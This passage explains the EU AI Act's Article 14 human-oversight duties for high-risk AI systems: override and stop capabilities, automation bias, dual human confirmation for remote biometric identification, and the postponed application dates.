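The EU's AI Act leans towards human authority. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They need a stop button or similar procedure that stops the system in a safe state.

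Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives people the ability to override a system but doesn't specify when they should use it. It mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but not the opposite mistake of overriding the machine too often. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a maximum rate of wrong overrides, so a company could comply and still have operators whose overrides increase expected harm.

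The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The second person adds less protection if both are looking at the same blurred photograph, because they may make the same mistake.

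These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists itself, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not apply directly to the shuttle or to an airliner, because the EU regulates both under separate vehicle and aviation laws. Lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write new AI rules under those laws. They could still adopt a rule like the one for TCAS, under which the operator normally defers to the machine but can still refuse.
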